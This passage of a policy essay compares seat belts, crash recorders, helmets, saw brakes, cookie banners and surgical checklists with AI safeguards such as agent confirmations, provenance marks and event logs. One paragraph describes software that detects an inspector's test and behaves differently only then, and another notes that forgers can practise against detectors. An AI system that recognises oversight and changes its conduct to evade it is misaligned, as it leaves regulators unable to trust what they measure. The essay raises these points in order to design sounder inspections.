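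The need for such a tool became clear in 2010, when Toyota faced complaints that its cars accelerated by themselves. At first, Toyota had only one computer in the United States that could read its recorders, but it then supplied more to NHTSA. The agency examined 58 crashed cars and found that in 35 of them the driver had not braked at all, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The recorders could therefore protect a manufacturer from blame, which gave carmakers a reason to install them.

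In 2015 Congress settled much of the privacy dispute by making the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions such as emergency medical care. NHTSA had proposed requiring recorders, but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because 99.6 percent of new 2017-model cars and light trucks already had them. Recorders became routine about two decades after carmakers began installing them widely, without a US law requiring them.

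Car crash recorders still miss some crashes. A mild collision may not trigger a recording, and a severe one can cut the power before the recorder finishes saving the data. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but the data must be anonymous and authorities may use it only for accident research. The data can therefore help make roads safer, but it does little to help a driver prove who caused a crash.

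### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of whether employers comply when they have to produce records about AI. Since July 2023, employers in the city that rely heavily on automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

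Soon after enforcement began, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 percent).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Employers also have a reason to stay silent, because an unfavorable audit could help applicants sue them, while fines start at no more than $500.

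The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Staff misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline.

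A rejected applicant rarely knows that a tool made the decision, let alone that an audit is missing, so complaints are a poor way to find violations. Event logs could have the same problem, because someone who has never seen a log can't know that it is incomplete.

### What developers and deployers log now

Leading AI developers record a great deal. Anthropic could count how often users approved Claude Code's prompts, and OpenAI could trace 10,000 actions by its programming agent. But these figures come from data the companies chose to collect and analyse, and they don't show whether a customer or regulator could get the log of a particular task.

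Developers may also delete data before a deployer needs it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI kept logs to detect misuse of its programming interface but normally deleted them within 30 days, unless the law required it to keep them longer. A business that builds a hiring tool on such a service and wants six months of records has to store them itself.

There seems to be no representative survey of what records deployers keep. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives one practitioner's view that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems. Even highly regulated businesses face the question of when a chatbot conversation or an agent's activity becomes a record they have to keep. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a lawyers' discussion,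 considers this question for financial services and other industries.

### Privacy, blame and cost

An AI log can reveal far more about a person than a flight recorder does. It may contain job applications, medical questions or private messages, sometimes from people who never chose to use the system. Other recorders limit this risk in different ways:

| Record | Contents | Retention | Main readers |
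|---|---|---|---|
| American cockpit voice recorder | Conversation and cockpit sounds | Last 2 hours, rising to 25 | Crash investigators |
| EU tachograph | Driving time, rest and speed | At least a year at the company | Employers and inspectors |
| American car recorder | A few seconds around a crash | Varies by device and crash | The owner, or others with consent or a court order |
| EU high-risk AI log | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Provider, deployer and authorities |

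Keeping only the last few hours of records would not work well for AI, because discrimination by a hiring tool may become visible only over hundreds of decisions. Restricting access is more promising. A company could keep names and full documents in a separate encrypted store, and put only references and hashes in the main log. Auditors could then look for patterns without reading anyone's application, and open the full record only for a complaint or an investigation.

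Removing names gives less protection when the records are conversations, because people often describe their lives in such detail that a chat can identify them without a name. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this invaded users' privacy.

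Pilots' protection from blame is also hard to copy. Crash investigators mainly want to prevent the next accident, so they can promise not to punish the crew. But a rejected job applicant may need the log as evidence against the employer, and keeping it out of court would defeat the log's purpose. A narrower law, modeled on the American truck rule, could stop employers from using AI logs to harass the staff who supervise the system, while still letting the people affected use the logs against the company.

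Storing logs costs very little. If an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month and each produces one megabyte of text, six months of logs take up 60 gigabytes, which cost $1.20 a month to store at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte a month. Reading the logs is much more expensive. European inspectors must check 3 percent of working days. If a company reviewed the same share of tasks and each review took ten minutes, it would need 50 hours of staff time a month.

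## Safety features that stalled or were withdrawn, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Seat belts, flight recorders and car crash recorders all met resistance but became routine, which is partly why people still tell their stories. Successes alone can't show what caused them, because features that failed may have had the same advantages. Early opposition, for example, doesn't reliably predict whether a feature will become routine. Carmakers fought air bags, which are now in every new car, and toolmakers fought a safety rule for saws that the US government has since abandoned.

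### Motorcycle helmets after 1976

By 1975, 47 American states required every motorcyclist to wear a helmet, and nearly all riders obeyed. In Colorado, observers found that 99.7 percent of riders wore one. Livingston, in *A Case for Helmet Use*, attributed the high compliance to how easily police could enforce the law. After Congress removed the federal penalties for states without such laws in 1976, and 27 states repealed or weakened theirs, helmet use fell to about 60 percent in Colorado, Kansas and South Dakota. Motorcyclist deaths nationwide rose 46 percent, from 3,312 in 1976 to 4,850 in 1979.

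The repeals can explain only part of that rise. IIHS's *Lax helmet laws have killed more than 20,000 motorcyclists, study shows* (2024) uses an estimate that a helmet cuts the risk of death by 37 percent. On that figure, a drop in use from 100 to 60 percent should multiply deaths by

(0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 1) / 0.63 = 1.23

That is a 23 percent rise, and only in the states that changed their laws. Motorcycling had also been growing since the early 1960s, which would have raised deaths everywhere.

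Estimates of how much repealing helmet laws increases motorcyclist deaths vary. *The effect of helmet law repeal on motorcycle fatalities* estimated that repeal raised the death rate by 10.4 to 33.3 percent. Earlier estimates ranged from almost nothing to nearly 40 percent, according to *Motorcyclist fatalities and the repeal of mandatory helmet wearing laws*, which itself found substantial increases.

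Congress later offered states new incentives to pass helmet laws, then withdrew those too in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Motorcycle Safety* (2008) reports that the number of states requiring all riders to wear helmets fell after each reversal. By 2024 only 17 states and the District of Columbia had such a requirement. IIHS estimates that requiring helmets for all riders in every state would have saved 22,058 lives between 1976 and 2022, or 11 percent of the riders who died.

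States repealed helmet laws even though helmets worked, police could see whether riders wore them, and officials counted the deaths. *Paternalism and its discontents* (Jones and Bayer, 2007) traces the repeals to arguments about personal liberty and to lobbying by riders' groups. The failure was more political than practical. Even without a law, about 60 percent of riders in those three states wore helmets, four times the share of drivers who wore seat belts in 1983.

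### Automatic belts

Automatic belts failed in a different way. Their rates of use were high, but they protected people less than expected. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Occupant Protection* (1992) compared the types on sale. The last column shows the reduction in the risk of death compared with cars whose ordinary belts were used at 1983 rates.

| Equipment | Belt use in 19 cities, 1991 | Reduction in deaths |
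|---|---|---|
| Motorized shoulder belt, no disconnect | 97% | 16% |
| Motorized shoulder belt, with disconnect | 91% | 7% (not significant) |
| Door-mounted shoulder belt | 74% | 8% (not significant) |
| Door-mounted lap and shoulder belt | 64% | 10% |
| Driver air bag with ordinary belt | 57% | 23% |

With motorized belts, the measured reduction in deaths was 16 percent compared with the 14 percent belt use of 1983. A full lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death by 45 percent, so the reduction should have been about 40 percent if 97 percent of people had worn one. One reason for the gap is that the motor moved only the shoulder belt into place. Drivers had to fasten the lap belt themselves, and in a North Carolina count only 29 percent did. Without the lap belt, a person can slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. People in severe crashes may also have worn belts less than the drivers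 observed at intersections. NHTSA cautioned that it was too early to rank the systems, because the margins of error overlapped.

General Motors attached its automatic lap and shoulder belt to the door so that people could leave it buckled as they got in and out. Nearly everyone unlatched it like an ordinary belt, according to the Transportation Research Board. Buyers preferred air bags, and by 1991 more new cars had a driver air bag than any one type of automatic belt. State laws requiring belt use had also weakened the case for automatic belts, since people who buckle up by habit don't need a belt that fastens itself. In 1991 Congress required air bags and ordinary belts in all cars built after September 1, 1997.

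### Table saws

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and each year about 30,000 Americans go to an emergency department after touching the blade. In 2003 inventors associated with the company SawStop asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require a safeguard. SawStop's saws send a small electrical signal through the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake stops the blade almost at once.

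CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The rule required that a saw cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a probe standing in for a finger and moving toward the blade at one meter per second, but it did not specify a technology. CPSC expected the rule to prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments, with a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

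The industry had already tried a cheaper remedy. Since 2010 its voluntary standard has called for improved blade guards that users can take off, but emergency visits showed no significant trend between 2010 (30,100) and 2021 (30,000). Users remove the guards to see the blade better or to make certain cuts. The toolmakers' own trade group examined 299 accidents and found that 35 percent involved saws with the new guards, and that more than half of those users had taken the guard off. Like the owners who unplugged their interlocks, they removed a safety feature that got in the way each time they used the product.

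The cost of the braking system fell on companies that did not own the technology. Redesigning each model would cost $100,000 to $700,000, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard Addressing Blade Contact Injuries* (2023), and the cheapest saws sold for $129. Volvo had let every carmaker use its three-point belt, but SawStop enforced its patents and in January 2017 won an order that kept a rival Bosch saw out of the country. Competitors therefore had reason to fear that a rule could make them dependent on SawStop.

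Under new leadership, the commission announced in August 2025 that it would drop the proposed saw rule along with several others. CPSC (2025) said that rules that "impose unnecessary costs, and reduce competition" were no longer priorities, but gave no new estimate for saws. The formal withdrawal came on September 29 (Federal Register, 2025), 22 years after the petition. In 1983 the Supreme Court had made NHTSA justify its repeal of the passive restraint rule, but the saw rule had never become final, so the commission was not repealing a rule.

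### Cookie banners

Since a 2009 amendment, European law has required websites to ask users before storing most cookies, or tracking files. Stricter rules on what counts as consent took effect in May 2018. Consent banners then spread almost everywhere, so they are a success in terms of adoption.

Consent banners have done much less to give people a real choice. In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined banners from the five most popular suppliers on 680 British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met minimal legal requirements. Many had no button for refusing on the first screen. In the researchers' experiment, removing that button raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Websites that earn money from tracking people also design the banners that ask for permission to do it.

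Enforcement has changed some cookie banners. France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million around the start of 2022 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and Google added a "reject all" button that spring. Nobody measures how much harm the banners prevent, so it is hard to say what the billions of clicks on them have achieved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people set their cookie choices once, in the browser.

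### Surgical checklists in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after staff began using it. From July 2010, Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used a checklist.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted a checklist. The death rate was 0.71 percent over 109,341 operations before and 0.65 percent over 106,370 operations after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Yet almost all large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100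 percent of operations.

The confidence interval runs from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, which rules out a benefit as large as the one in the 2009 study, but not a small one. If the measured difference of 0.06 percentage points was real, the checklist saved about 64 lives in those three months.

Supporters of the checklist blamed the way Ontario introduced it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) reported that Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted the near-perfect compliance figures. Hospitals report their own figures, and often a nurse in the operating room decides whether the team completed the list. In Global News' *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont., study suggests*, the Scottish health official Jason Leitch said that a "tick-box exercise" would not get junior staff to speak up. Atul Gawande,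 who led the checklist's development, objected that nobody would judge a seat belt rule after three months.

Gawande's point about time is reasonable, but the seat belt is a bad example of it, because seat belt laws did show results that fast. In New York, belt use more than tripled within three months. A belt protects its wearer the first time it is fastened properly, while a checklist works partly by changing how a team talks, which may well take longer.

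Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that few critics had considered the simpler explanation that the checklist never worked as well as the early studies suggested. Teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts only operations with a completed checklist makes it look more effective than it is. The Ontario study's own before-and-after comparison had no control group either.

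Scotland's experience supports the case for the checklist. Its national safety program, which included the checklist, was associated with a 36.6 percent relative fall in deaths after surgery, while patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The program included other measures, so the fall can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

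Ontario's completion figures have stayed just as high, at 99.2 percent for the first half of 2023 according to Health Quality Ontario's *Surgical Safety Checklist Completion*. Because the figure is nearly always 99 percent, it is of little use for finding the hospitals where staff tick the boxes without talking to one another.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Five factors might explain these outcomes. In the table, a factor scores 2 if it favors routine and effective use, 1 if it is mixed, and 0 if it is unfavorable.

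| Case | Low effort at each use | Those who pay also benefit | Outsiders can see use | Authorities can check at will | Someone counts the harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Motorcycle helmet | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Automatic belt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Blade-stopping saw | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Surgical checklist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
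| Cookie banner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the scores follow from the histories. The automatic belt gets a 1 for visibility because an unfastened lap belt is hard to see from outside. The saw gets a 1 because users can switch the brake off, for instance to cut wet wood. The brake benefits users but not the companies that had to redesign their saws. Staff carry out the surgical checklist for the patient's benefit and out of public view.

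Seat belts and motorcycle helmets have identical scores, yet seat belt laws spread while helmet laws collapsed. The scores therefore can't predict whether a rule will survive politically, but they do better at predicting what happens while it is in force. Helmets and motorized shoulder belts reached use rates above 90 percent, while the checklist and the cookie banner, which had the lowest scores, became tasks that people could complete without achieving their purpose.

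Six cases are too few to test five features, and anyone who scores the cases already knows how they ended. Adding up the scores also treats the features as equally important, though nobody has shown that they are. The table is best used to compare the AI safeguards with earlier cases, not to calculate their chances.

### Scores for the three AI safeguards

| | Agent confirmation | Provenance mark | Event log |
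|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort at each use | 0: a decision at every prompt | 1: software adds the mark, but viewers must notice a label | 2: recording is automatic |
| Those who pay also benefit | 1: the user, but also others whom an action could harm | 0: toolmakers and websites pay, viewers benefit | 0: companies pay, mostly for other people's protection |
| Outsiders can see use | 1: software records the answer, not the attention | 1: some marks need a company's own detector | 0: the log stays inside the company |
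| Authorities can check at will | 1: they can plant test cases, with the developer's help | 2: they can post marked files and count the labels | 1: they can ask for the log if the law gives them access |
| Someone counts the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 |

All three safeguards score about the same as the cookie banner and the surgical checklist. Even if every 1 in the table were raised to a 2, confirmations and provenance marks would each score 6 and logs would score 4, all still below the automatic belt and the saw.

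The three safeguards have different weaknesses that the totals don't show. Confirmations require repeated effort, and a 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence that people are paying attention, as is a 99 percent completion rate for checklists. Logs require almost no effort when the system writes them, but nobody outside the company can tell whether anyone reads them. Provenance marks are the easiest to check, as shown by the audits that found many unlabelled posts, but the companies that must preserve them gain little from it.

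Only the last row is the same for all three. Nobody keeps a reliable count of the harm done by agents' unwanted actions, by fakes that fooled people, or by automated decisions that nobody could later reconstruct. In Ontario, researchers used records of deaths to discover that near-perfect compliance had not brought the promised benefit. Without a similar count, an AI safeguard could fail in the same way for years before anyone found out.

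### Inspections at will and inspections after a complaint

In 2002 belt use was 80 percent in American states with primary enforcement and 69 percent in the rest, according to the Transportation Research Board. State comparisons suggest that primary enforcement caused much of that gap. AI regulators face a similar choice between testing any system on any day, as under primary enforcement, and waiting for a complaint or an accident, as under secondary enforcement.

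Suppose 1,000 companies must keep logs and 300 don't. If the people affected rarely know that a log should exist, a regulator that relies on complaints might receive one a year, roughly what New York City received about its hiring law. A regulator that tests 50 companies at random each year would expect to find 15 violators, and could estimate that about 30 percent of all companies break the rule, give or take 13 points. Random tests therefore deter violations and also show how common they are, as roadside counts do for seat belt use. Regulators can't get that estimate from complaints, however many arrive.

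On paper, Europe has chosen the stronger kind of oversight. The AI Act gives national authorities the powers they already have over other products, including unannounced inspections and buying products under a false identity, and lets them use these powers remotely. It is unclear whether they will have the staff to do so. American rules lean more toward waiting for companies to report. California's law on large AI developers, for example, relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports from the companies.

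Inspectors also need a definite standard to test against. A US law of 1838 required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected but did not define a safe boiler, so standards varied from port to port and boats kept exploding. In 1852 Congress specified materials and a pressure test, and in 1871 it put a single federal service in charge. The technical standards for the EU's AI Act are late, so European inspectors are closer to the position of the 1838 inspectors than to that of the inspectors after 1852.

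Software can be written to recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that traffic police never had. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. An AI company could likewise label every file from a known inspector's account, but not every file from other users. Tests that inspectors can run at will are therefore much more useful if they look like ordinary use.

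AI regulators have reason to be cautious about copying primary enforcement. Stricter seat belt laws raised use much more than they reduced deaths, perhaps because they mainly persuaded careful drivers. Inspections of AI companies might similarly improve the records of careful companies first. Police stops also burden people unequally. Inspecting companies avoids that injustice, though a small company will feel the cost of an inspection more than a large one.

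### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers know how much a seat belt helps the person wearing it, but they disagree about how many lives belt use saves across a country. NHTSA once estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saves 250 lives a year, a figure the National Academies cite, while Cohen and Einav estimated 136. Both estimates rely on counts of deaths, miles and belt use that anyone can check. For AI safeguards, there is no agreed list of harms, and the companies hold most of the data on how much people use their systems. A rise in reported incidents could mean more danger, more use or better reporting.

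AI products also change much faster than cars. A belt trial from the 1970s is still informative because the three-point belt works the same way today. Anthropic tested its permission prompts and then changed the default within months, which meant that much of the evidence concerned a setting many users no longer had. If a regulator needs five years to write a rule about a particular screen or button, that feature may be gone before the rule is finished. Rules that specify a result, such as the 3.5 millimeter limit for saws, stay relevant longer, provided someone can measure the result.

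The 45 percent reduction in risk from seat belts is fairly stable because crashes do not adapt to them. People who forge pictures or hijack AI agents can practise against a detector until they beat it, so a watermark detector's success rate can fall after it has been measured. Tachographs are a better comparison here because drivers had a motive to cheat them.

Some differences make AI easier to protect than cars. A new car standard spreads only as owners replace old cars, whereas a developer can add a safeguard to every copy of an online product in a day, and remove a faulty one as quickly. But mistakes can spread just as fast. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A company can also weaken a safeguard everywhere overnight, and outsiders may not notice unless they keep testing. Downloadable models are an exception,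 because their developers can't update copies that people run on their own machines.

### Writers who use car safety as a model for AI

Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* takes its title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars and argues that AI companies are repeating the carmakers' objections. An industry first denies the harm, then asks for more research, then claims that customers will buy safety if they want it. Once a rule takes effect, the industry finds that complying costs less than expected and advertises its safety features.

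The essay's best argument is that markets can't reward safety that buyers can't observe. A customer can compare prices and styling, but can't judge how a suspension will behave in an emergency or how a drug will affect a fetus. The argument also applies well to AI, because an employer can't tell from a demonstration whether a hiring tool discriminates, and a rejected applicant can tell even less. Table saws suggest that hidden risks are not the whole problem. Everyone can see that a blade is dangerous, and saws that stop on contact have been on sale since 2004, yet injuries have not fallen.

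The essay overstates how strong the historical pattern is as evidence. The pattern is drawn from cars and thalidomide, two cases in which regulators turned out to be right, so it has the selection problem of any history of successes. Industries object to bad rules as well as good ones, and the carmakers' warning that air bags could kill children was correct. Buyers did not always ignore safety either, and NHTSA noted that by 1989 people were willing to pay extra for better protection.

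### Writers who reject it

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, policy researchers Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson from driverless cars. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have helped the cars spread, but passed neither after safety groups objected. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, though Frazier and Thierer don't claim that the bills would have saved them all. They argue that a rule that delays a safer technology also causes deaths, and that nobody holds the regulator responsible because the victims can't be identified.

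Some advocates of self-driving cars accept that seat belts and backup cameras helped, but argue that these only make human drivers a little safer, while a machine never gets drunk or tired. Rules designed around current practice may therefore protect the more dangerous option. This argument should be taken seriously when applied to AI in medicine or driving.

It is less convincing about what Congress could have known in 2017. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless fleet would have had to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe, and no company had driven nearly that far. The case is stronger now that driverless cars have a much longer record.

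Delaying a safety rule can also lead to deaths. The passive restraint requirement took full effect in 1989 instead of 1973, and every year in between people died in cars without air bags. So whether the argument from delay favors or opposes a rule depends on whether the rule requires something that reduces harm or holds it back. Event logs and provenance marks rarely keep a useful product off the market, though they add costs. Confirmation prompts come closer to what Frazier and Thierer fear, since they slow down every user, including those whose agent would have made no mistakes.

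Frazier and Thierer also object to the more than 1,500 AI proposals they count as pending across the country, and they want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. Conflicting rules would be expensive for a product used in every state. But differences between states also produced much of the evidence on seat belts, because researchers could measure the effects of belt laws that states passed at different times. A national AI rule could still allow some of this measurement if it began on randomly assigned dates for different companies.
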